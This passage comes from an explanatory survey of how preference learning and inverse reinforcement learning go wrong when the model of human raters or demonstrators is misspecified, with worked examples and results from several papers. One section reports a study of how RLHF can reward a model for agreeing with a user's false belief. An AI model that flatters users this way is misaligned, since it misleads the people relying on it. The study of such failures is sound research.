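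### When the features break the rule

Li and Duan's third condition holds if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, or any other whose contours are ellipses. Features of text often don't follow such a distribution. Some are binary, such as whether a reply contains the correct answer, and a dataset that mixes programming questions with requests for poems will have separate clusters. Adding the square of a feature, such as length, will usually break the condition too. The theorem also assumes fixed features, but developers often retrain the network that produces them.

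A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, each friendly remark is worth 1, and these values add up. A careful designer collects comparisons in which the two replies differ only in correctness or only by one friendly remark. Raters follow the logistic curve but answer at random 10 per cent of the time, and the learner ignores the random answers.

Raters pick the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, since half of their random answers are right by luck. From this, the learner infers a score gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Raters pick the friendlier of two otherwise equal replies 71 per cent of the time, which gives an inferred gap of 0.89. The learner has ranked the two features correctly and predicts every comparison in its data perfectly. But suppose it then compares a plain correct answer, whose true score is 10, with a wrong answer that contains four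 friendly remarks and has a true score of 4. It scores the wrong answer higher, at 3.54 against 2.94.

More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the mistake. The random answers cap majorities at 95 per cent, which shrinks the learner's estimates of big gaps much more than its estimates of small ones. The mistake only shows when the learner has to weigh one big gap against several small ones, which none of the comparisons required. A policy that can add any number of friendly remarks will easily produce such cases.

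### One score for people who disagree

So far, all raters have shared the same true scores. Suppose instead that 60 people prefer A by 1 unit, 40 people prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the option they prefer. A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But choosing B would give the 40 people a total benefit of 400 units, while choosing A would give the 60 people a total of 60. Asking a million more people from the same population would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

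The result changes if people make mistakes. If each of them follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the 60 who slightly prefer A will choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while the 40 who strongly prefer B will almost never choose A. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and the learner correctly puts B ahead, though by 0.25 when the true average gap is 3.4. Only the noise in people's answers reflects how much they care. More reliable raters can therefore make this failure worse. With β = 2, which makes everyone twice as reliable, A would win 53 per cent of comparisons and the learner would again choose the worse option.

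*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the general problem of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the rater is. It proves that ordinary preference learning then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. Counting wins kept the order correct when raters agreed, because an option that wins more often is better if everyone shares the same true scores. In a mixed population, an option can win more often because it is acceptable to more people against more alternatives, and it may not be the option that does the most good.

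Some hidden context is less harmful. In another of Cramer's simulations, leaving out a feature unrelated to the one being studied reduced the studied feature's coefficient from 1.00 to 0.66, but left its average effect on the probability of choice unchanged. A missing variable like this acts as extra noise. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the missing variable is which group a person belongs to, and it does more harm because it reverses the preference.

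*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much benefit can be lost. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit from the learned policy. In the example, where people made no mistakes, the ratio is 400 to 60, or 6.7, and raising the minority's stakes could make it as large as you like. Gölz and colleagues assumed that each person follows Bradley-Terry, but still found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to the base policy. Depending on which pairs raters see, it can even be unlimited.

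### Preferences that fit no score

A group's choices may not fit any ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Each rater is consistent, but no set of scores for the responses can reproduce all three majority preferences.

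Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, construct an example with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. Responses *a* and *b* agree with the user, while *c* and *d* correct the mistake. Raters' preferences among *b*, *c* and *d* form a cycle, since they prefer *b* to *d* 98 per cent of the time, *d* to *c* 94 per cent, and *c* to *b* 64 per cent. Response *a* loses to all three, with 49 per cent against *b*, 41 per cent against *c* and 13 per cent against *d*.

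Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for *a* against *c* plus the log-odds for *c* against *d* should equal the log-odds for *a* against *d*. Here the sum is −3.17, but the actual value is −1.94. The learner fits the best scores it can, using random pairs of the base policy's replies. The table's fourth column gives each response's chance of beating a random reply, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

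| Response | Effect | Share of replies | Beats a random reply | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | Corrects | 30% | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| *b* | Agrees | 50% | 50.6% | 0.024 |
| *a* | Agrees | 10% | 43.2% | −0.274 |
| *d* | Corrects | 10% | 43.1% | −0.281 |

The scores follow the Borda order exactly, with *c* first and *d* last, even though raters prefer *d* to *c* 94 per cent of the time. Response *d* scores badly because it nearly always loses to *b*, which makes up half of all replies. If the base policy produced *b* less often, *d* would rise in the ranking even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

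Shapira and colleagues asked whether the learned reward would favour agreeing with the user. Averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response, the raters' log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07. The misfit reversed the raters' bias, in this case in favour of the truth. This was luck, because if the labels "agrees" and "corrects" were swapped, the raters would favour correction and the reward would favour agreement.

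They also prove a limit on this kind of reversal. The reward must lean the same way as the raters if the raters' lean is larger than ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities stay between 10 and 90 per cent, an average error of one percentage point can reverse only a lean smaller than about 0.11. If they range from 1 to 99 per cent, the same error could reverse a lean of up to about 1. The guarantee is weakest where raters are nearly unanimous, because a tiny change in probability there corresponds to a large change in score.

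### Uses that depend on the size of a gap

A perfect ranking is not enough for decisions that involve risk. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example, with true scores of 3, 1 and 0, are outcomes of a task. An assistant can settle for B, or try something that leads to A if it works and C if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 33 per cent. With the learned scores of 5.6, 1.7 and 0, the threshold falls to 30 per cent, so the assistant will wrongly gamble when the chance is between the two. The error is small because the logistic and normal curves are close. Scholz and Bürkner left the normal-based link out of a simulation of over a million models because its results are usually almost indistinguishable from those of the logistic link. Other links can cause larger errors, as happened with the friendly remarks.

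Ranking options correctly is also not enough when a learner has to make trade-offs. A learner that adds rewards over many steps, or subtracts a penalty set by an engineer, uses the size of each score as well as the order.

So is RLHF in its usual form. Developers generally limit how far training can move a policy from the base policy, and they measure the distance by KL divergence, which says how different two probability distributions are. The best policy under such a limit multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by an exponential function of its score:

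π(response) ∝ π_base(response) × exp(score / τ),

where a smaller τ allows a bigger change. Best-of-N treats a response that is slightly ahead the same as one that is far ahead, but this formula gives the second a much bigger boost. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, works out how accurate the scores have to be. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes nothing. Nor does multiplying every score by the same positive number, as long as the developer fixes the KL divergence and adjusts τ to match. Any other distortion can change the policy, including one that preserves the order.

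The size of the highest scores matters most when optimisation is strong, because the exponential then magnifies them. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare responses with very high scores can reverse which kind of behaviour training encourages.

Kallus simulated the effect of a wrong link with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. The simulated raters followed a curve that ranged from logistic to the nearly flat one in the first table, where a gap of 1 produces a majority of only 56 per cent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model, did well when the curve was logistic and got worse as the curve moved away from it. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which also treats the link as unknown, warns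 that the loss from wrongly assuming Bradley-Terry "could be non-negligible".

Comparisons can reveal the curve as well as the scores because gaps have to add up. The gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, and it wouldn't if a learner stretched large gaps more than small ones. Kallus shows that with at least three responses to a prompt and enough variety among them, the only distortion left is a change of scale, which is harmless under a fixed KL limit. This removes the need to guess the right curve, but it still assumes that one set of scores and one curve describe everybody. It can't recover how much the 40 people cared about B, or find a ranking in circular preferences.

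## Which errors about a demonstrator leave the inferred goal usable?

A demonstrator has to find a good course of action and carry it out, whereas a rater only has to say which of two answers is better, so a learner can be wrong about more things when it models a demonstrator. People misjudge how the world works, look only a few steps ahead and overlook some of their options. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores these failings will attribute their effects to the person's goals.

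Some errors about a demonstrator leave the inferred reward usable, and Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which ones. Which errors qualify depends on how closely the inferred reward has to match the true one.

### Rewards that lead to the same decisions

Two reward functions have the same optimal policies in an environment if the same policies are best under both. They have the same ordering of policies if they rank every pair of policies the same way. The same ordering is the stricter standard, and it matters when the best policy is unavailable. Suppose a commuter likes the train best, then the bus, then a taxi. A learner that ranks the train first but the taxi above the bus will correctly recommend the train, but if the trains stop running, it will wrongly recommend a taxi over the bus.

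Each standard sorts reward functions into equivalence classes, which are groups whose members all agree with each other. A learner succeeds if it finds any member of the class that contains the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same ordering exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
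- Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. With γ = 0.9, a state with a potential of 10 adds 9 to the step that enters it and takes 10 from the step that leaves it. A loss of 10 one step later is worth 9 now, so the visit is exactly as attractive as before.
- Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, paying 1 in both is equivalent to paying 2 in one and nothing in the other.

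Potential shaping cancels out only for one discount factor, and redistribution cancels out only for one set of transition probabilities. A change to the reward that is harmless in one environment can therefore reverse decisions in another.

### Errors that a harmless change can absorb

Write f for the learner's human model, which turns a reward function into a policy, and g for the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward that f would turn into the behaviour it saw. Skalse and Abate's key lemma gives the condition under which that reward is always equivalent to the true one. There must be some harmless change t such that

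g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R.

The lemma requires the person to act as the model would predict for someone whose goals differ from theirs in a way that doesn't matter. It also requires that the model, if it were true, would give an equivalent reward.

A wrong β meets this condition because it only rescales the reward. As in the tea example, the rescaling does harm only if the learner compares the reward with a value from elsewhere, such as a price.

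The lemma gives very different results for the three standard human models. One model assumes that the person is optimal, so the learner treats whatever the person does in each state as the full list of best actions. A single slip adds a wrong action to the list, and any good action the person never takes is left off. The optimality model therefore tolerates no misspecification. It can't recover the ordering of policies even from a perfect demonstrator, because the learner can't work out which policy comes second from the best one alone.

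Boltzmann rationality tolerates many more errors if the goal is only to find the same optimal policies. The person can depart from the exponential formula in any way, as long as they give every action some probability and choose the best actions most often. Suppose the commuter takes the train 60 per cent of the time, a taxi 30 per cent and the bus 10 per cent, because they are often too tired to walk to the bus stop. A learner with β = 1 infers that the taxi is better than the bus by log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1. It wrongly ranks the taxi above the bus but still identifies the train as the best choice. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner must also recover the ordering, the only error it can make is a wrong β.

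The third model is maximal causal entropy, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus at every step for keeping their choices random. Such a person allows for their own future mistakes. They may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections, because they might miss a connection. The action they choose most often is therefore not always the best one.

| Human model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ordering |
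|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person tries every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Skalse and Abate place maximal causal entropy between the other two models. Their results explain why noisy but sensible people are easy to learn from even when the model assumes the wrong shape for the noise. The results don't guarantee a usable goal when a person's most common choice is a mistake, as when Alice puts off her tedious task every day in Steinhardt and Evans's example.

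### Whether small errors stay small

Under the lemma, a reward is either equivalent to the true one or not. Hong and colleagues asked whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's choices and the predicted ones, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

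Hong and colleagues first prove that a tiny error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and for any human model and set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as you like and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half its maximum possible value.

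In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner must infer whether they want a high number or a low one. Suppose that people who want low numbers also have an unusual preference for numbers extremely close to 1. If the only choice the learner sees is 1, it will conclude that the person wants high numbers. The preference covers such a narrow range that it hardly affects the overall probabilities. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the proof places the person's quirks exactly where the data are. New demonstrations from the same person would almost always fall outside the range those quirks affect.

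Their second result is a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the states that the person visits. The guarantee requires both the person's choices and the model's predictions to be strongly log-concave. This means that as a reward parameter moves steadily in one direction, the logarithm of each action's probability follows a curve that bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. An action that has started to become less likely can then never become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better should not send them back to vanilla.

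The condition can fail even in very simple tasks, though it sounds natural. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move when a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee may be weak. For a choice between two options under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the curve has curvature p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first option. If the gap in reward is at most 1, then c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If the gap can reach 5, the multiplier is about 300. The multiplier grows because a nearly certain choice reveals little about the size of the gap, as with nearly unanimous raters.

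People may also have false beliefs about what their actions will do. For this case, Hong and colleagues set a limit on the KL divergence itself:

KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)².

Here Δ is the largest difference, over all actions, between the outcome probabilities the person believes and those the learner assumes. The limit grows with the square of the horizon because a false belief about one step can distort the value of everything after it, and the person can make the same mistake at every later step. The term 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so looking ten times further ahead raises the limit a hundredfold.

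This is an upper bound on the error, not a measurement of how fast errors grow, and it is often too high to be useful. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a Δ of 0.01, the bound on the KL divergence is 8 at γ = 0.9 and 800 at γ = 0.99. Even a divergence of 8 would mean the model underestimated the probability of a typical choice by a factor of about 3,000.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, errors in the inferred value of a goal were far below the ceiling. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3, with lava on the way, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. With γ = 0.98, the ceiling's horizon term was 2,500, but the error grew less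 than in proportion to the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then gave the learner human models that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation in varying proportions. The more of the imitation a model contained, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

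These experiments are encouraging but narrow. The learner only had to infer a single number, so it could not mistake one goal for a combination of others. The human models also improved by moving directly towards the true model. In practice, a designer might correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it, which could make the inferred reward less accurate.

### The case that inference is fragile

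Skalse and Abate (2024) later reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*: very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They have three objections to Hong and colleagues' analysis.

Skalse and Abate's most basic objection is to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for tea are close together but lead to opposite decisions, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same one. Skalse and Abate also reject the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They call log-concavity opaque because Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it.

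The objection about distance is right in general but applies less to the experiments. In the gridworlds, the waypoint's known value of 1 fixed the scale, and in Lunar Lander the unknown number was a position. The other two objections are harder to answer because the guarantee depends on the assumptions they question.

Skalse and Abate compare reward functions using STARC distance, which ignores changes that don't affect how a reward orders policies. They replace each reward function with the smallest one that potential shaping and redistribution can turn it into, scale both results to a length of 1, and halve the distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 if the two rewards order policies the same way, 1 if they have opposite orderings, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated, as almost all pairs are. A small STARC distance also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If an agent switches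 to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high, its loss under the true reward is at most a fixed multiple of the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies.

They prove that, by this measure, no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, such as Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a distance below 1 if the person may depart even slightly from the model. This is because someone with a tiny preference for tea behaves almost exactly like someone with a tiny preference for coffee, so a slight departure can make one look like the other. Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on decisions.

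More surprisingly, they show that a learner can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 if its discount factor differs at all from the person's. A version of their example shows why. Ann and Ben can each travel straight to a destination or stop on the way, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Going straight is worth 1 more to Ann than stopping. The same is true for Ben, except that stopping would also get him a loan of 180, with 200 to repay one step later. He values the loan at 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0, so he behaves exactly like Ann.

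A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will infer the same reward for Ann and Ben. But an agent that plans with 0.89 and has Ben's true reward would value the loan at 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, and would stop. With Ann's true reward, it would go straight, so the inferred reward must be wrong for at least one of them.

This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues. Their similar limit for wrong discount factors also rises with the largest reward, and for Ben it allows a KL divergence of more than 700, so it rules out almost nothing. They also assume that a single reward fits the behaviour best, which excludes cases like this one, where two different rewards explain it equally well.

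Errors about how the world responds have the same effect. Suppose a person is walking on slippery ground, where a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Steps to the left have the same values with the signs reversed. A step to the right averages 1 under both functions, so they produce identical behaviour. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, going right is better under the first function and going left is better under the second. A learner that wrongly thinks the ground was firm will infer the same reward whichever function the person has, so its inference will be wrong for at least one of them.

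These are worst-case theorems, so a single reward function that serves as a counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would produce a nearly correct ordering. The later theorems show that this isn't true for every reward, but it may still be true for most. Skalse and Abate accept that a learner might avoid the problem if there is good reason to limit it to certain rewards. For example, if only one transition in the environment earns a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best.

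Hong and colleagues' experiments had a restriction of this kind, since the learner was given everything about the reward except one number. Their results are good evidence for tasks where the designer knows that much. Skalse and Abate's theorems are the better guide when a learner has to infer from scratch what someone wants. Borrowing, saving and investing all involve large gains and losses that nearly cancel over time, so Ben's loan is less contrived than it may look, even though the sums are about 200 times larger than the preference at stake.

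### Options the person never had

Some errors concern what the person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye and she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A learner that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

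To see how much such errors matter, the researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across four gridworlds containing lava. The agent was given the value of reaching the goal but had to infer how the person felt about lava and route length. It was also given a wrong list of the routes the person could have shown. They measured regret, or how much less reward the agent earned than it would have with the correct list. Negative regret means the wrong list helped.

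| The learner's list of options | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in all five cases, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the agent did. When the person could choose the best option, a list that was too short did harm on average, and a list that was too long did exactly the same amount of good. Swapping the true list with the learner's list turns any loss into an equal gain, provided the person would choose the same thing from both. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret then averages zero if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. This success is accidental and depends on errors in opposite directions being equally common, which they are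 not when a designer makes the same mistake every time.

The worst average was 2.059, but the maximum was 24.7. In one simulation, the person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list of options left out the worse route and included several shorter ones with less lava. This made the person's choice the worst on the list, so the learner inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

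Freedman and colleagues suggest making the list of options too long if in doubt. If it includes everything the person turned down, their choice can't be the worst option on it. This advice can fail, as with the peanut shopper, where the learner went wrong by including a packet she never saw.

A small, natural misunderstanding can also lead to high regret. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The learner assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, which led to a regret of 0.666. A designer can catch some errors of this kind when people do something the learner's model rules out, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the agent then fall back on a safe default. But in every simulation they ran, the person's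 choice was one the learner's model allowed, so this warning would never have appeared.

### When inference is worse than a guess

The people in those simulations chose the best option they knew about. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, instead simulated people who plan badly. They altered one part at a time of the calculation that gives each action its value, making some people short-sighted, some too optimistic, and some too confident in their control over chance. The learner began with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible reward function, and updated it after watching the person. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality could end up giving the true reward a lower probability than its prior did.

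In one gridworld, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a distant one. The learner assumes the person weighed both, so it infers the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one.

Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In one set of environments with 64 possible reward functions, a learner that thought them all equally likely would score 4.2, while one that gave the true reward a probability of 0.1 per cent would score 6.9. A learner that is sure a goal is worth 3 when it is really worth 4 would also score very badly, but it might still act correctly. The log-loss results therefore show that the learner's beliefs were less accurate than a uniform guess, but they don't show that its behaviour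 was worse. They are also compatible with Hong and colleagues' experiments, in which errors shrank as the bias did, because Chan and colleagues tested severe biases as well as mild ones.

A rough idea of a person's bias can be enough to infer a usable goal. A learner given the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held even when the learner's model mixed up two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning window.

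A short-sighted person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the learner has an accurate model of them. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into a lane of traffic, each with one of four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 for a random guess. The loss was only 0.690 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, because those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. Even an accurate human model may therefore fail to produce a usable goal, since rational people with different goals may behave alike.

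Behaviour can also be hard to explain by any simple goal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who tends to ignore ice when planning a route. On ice, the car slips sideways 40 per cent of the time and may hit a traffic cone or a parked car. Attention-aware inverse planning starts from a known goal and estimates from behaviour what the driver tends to notice or ignore.

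For comparison, Banerjee and colleagues ran inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of the driver's journeys. They supplied the true rewards for reaching the goal and for collisions. The algorithm could add a reward or penalty for driving on ice, change the discount factor and adjust two kinds of random error. The best-fitting policy was more erratic than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the policy crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

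Banerjee and colleagues tried only a small family of rewards in one scene, so a more complicated reward might fit the driver better. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. A reward with a separate value for every action in every position could therefore reproduce the driver's average choices, even though the driver has no such preferences. A poor fit is a valuable warning because a more flexible reward function can improve the fit without making the human model more accurate.

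### Why the original environment hides the damage

When a Boltzmann learner has fitted someone's behaviour, the best action under the inferred reward is the one the person took most often, so an agent that optimises this reward in the same environment always takes that action. The agent does better than the person if their most common choices were good, but repeats those choices if they were mistakes. An observer who judges the agent by how well it matches the person will not notice these mistakes.

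The inferred reward becomes unreliable when the environment changes, because it includes values that make up for the error in the human model only in the original setting. A learner that explained the careless driver's behaviour by a liking for ice could copy the driver well on the same road, but might seek out ice on a different one.

Even a perfect human model doesn't remove this problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models, demonstrations always leave some doubt about the reward. This doubt is harmless if the agent uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but not necessarily in a new one. On the slippery ground, for instance, a learner with correct assumptions still couldn't tell which way the person would go if the ground were firm. A new starting point is safe if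 the learner knows how the person behaves in every state, because potential shaping and redistribution cancel out wherever the agent begins.

The obvious remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. A few steps on firm ground would show which way the person wanted to go. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that two environments are enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Its algorithm chooses the environment for each new demonstration, and it learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed. The algorithm requires the demonstrator's noise level to be known. If the model of the human is wrong, the guarantees hold only with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal.

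A designer can also use a second environment as a test, by inferring a reward in one environment and checking whether it predicts what the same person does in the other, where the errors in the reward and in the human model may no longer cancel. This would probably expose the error of the learner that inferred that the driver liked ice. It would not expose a bias that the person has in every environment, like the addiction of Steinhardt and Evans's smoker.

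## Why can a cruder model of the person make a better assistant?

The demonstrators in the previous section were just doing their own tasks. People who know that a machine is learning from them may teach it instead, like the person who made one paperclip and one staple for the office-supplies robot. A human model that allows for teaching describes these people more accurately, but Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found that it can produce a worse assistant than a model that assumes people just do the task. They argue that the simpler assumption is safer when nobody knows how the person will behave.

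### Walking on the grass

Milli and Dragan imagine a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches someone who does know make a single trip, for which both routes are equally good. They define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- A literal human just does the task. If grass is allowed, she picks either route with equal probability. If it is forbidden, she keeps to the pavement.
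- A literal robot assumes that the human is literal.
- A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach a literal robot. If grass is allowed, she always walks on it.
- A pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic. Some researchers call it pragmatic.

Suppose both robots start with a probability of 1/2 that grass is forbidden. If the person walks on the grass, both conclude that it is allowed. If she takes the pavement, they disagree. A literal human would always take the pavement if grass were forbidden and would take it half the time if grass were allowed, so the literal robot raises the probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3. The pedagogic robot assumes that anyone allowed to walk on the grass would have done so, and becomes certain that it is forbidden.

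Either robot can be wrong about whether the person is teaching. A literal robot watching a teacher ends up less certain than it could be, while a pedagogic robot watching someone who isn't teaching ends up certain and, if grass is allowed, wrong half the time.

These mistakes can affect what the robot does when it later makes a trip of its own. Suppose crossing the grass is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and taking the pavement is worth 0. After watching the person use the pavement, the literal robot still sees a 1/3 chance that grass is allowed. The expected value of crossing is therefore 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, which is above zero, so the literal robot crosses the grass while the pedagogic robot stays on the pavement.

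| Robot | Human | Payoff if grass is allowed | Payoff if forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

### A proof in three lines

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, with ties possible, in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff, H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then:

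1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when working with R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The proof allows the human to be irrational in any way, provided that her attempts to teach a literal robot don't make things worse. It also requires each robot to respond as well as possible to the kind of human it assumes.

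The theorem shows that one mismatch is worse than the other, but that doesn't settle which robot to build, because the theorem compares mismatches that involve different people, and a designer has to choose one robot for a mixed population. The theorem does show that the literal robot's two payoffs always lie between the pedagogic robot's best and worst. In the grass example, the literal robot gets 1 from everybody, while the pedagogic robot gets 1.5 from teachers and 0.75 from everyone else. The pedagogic robot therefore has the higher average if more than a third of people teach. Choosing the literal robot means accepting a lower payoff with teachers to get a higher one with everyone else. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people teach and how closely they follow the model of a teacher.

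### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016 from 60 people recruited online. Each person moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each step on a given colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. People earned two cents for every point.

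One group of participants, who were tested on literal behaviour, earned points only for their own moves. The other group learned that someone else would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. This second group was more likely than the first to visit several safe colours, and some of them walked in loops over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe.

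Both robots started by assigning equal probability to the eight reward functions, updated these probabilities after every move and guessed the most probable function. The pedagogic robot assumed that people receive a bonus whenever a move increases the probability that a literal robot assigns to the true reward function. It used the parameters that best fit these demonstrations in earlier research.

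As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. The pedagogic robot should have been more accurate with people who were teaching, but the literal robot did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the unexpected result had to come from differences between the model and real teachers.

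Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach weren't doing it, so they checked which model described each person better. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70 per cent of the teaching group. When they simulated a population in which 70 per cent followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

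Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and simply doing the task, choosing afresh at every move. This model fitted the group best with an even split. Even a model that was 99 per cent pedagogic and 1 per cent literal fitted far better than a purely pedagogic one, probably because the pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made. If everyone split their moves evenly, the pedagogic robot would still be right 97 per cent of the time. With the split estimated for each individual, its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent, so variation between people caused much of the drop.

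This explains only part of the result. A pedagogic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot, but with real teachers it didn't. Real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. They consider this the better reason for preferring the literal robot, since it worked despite differences nobody had thought to simulate.

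### Better predictions, worse inferences

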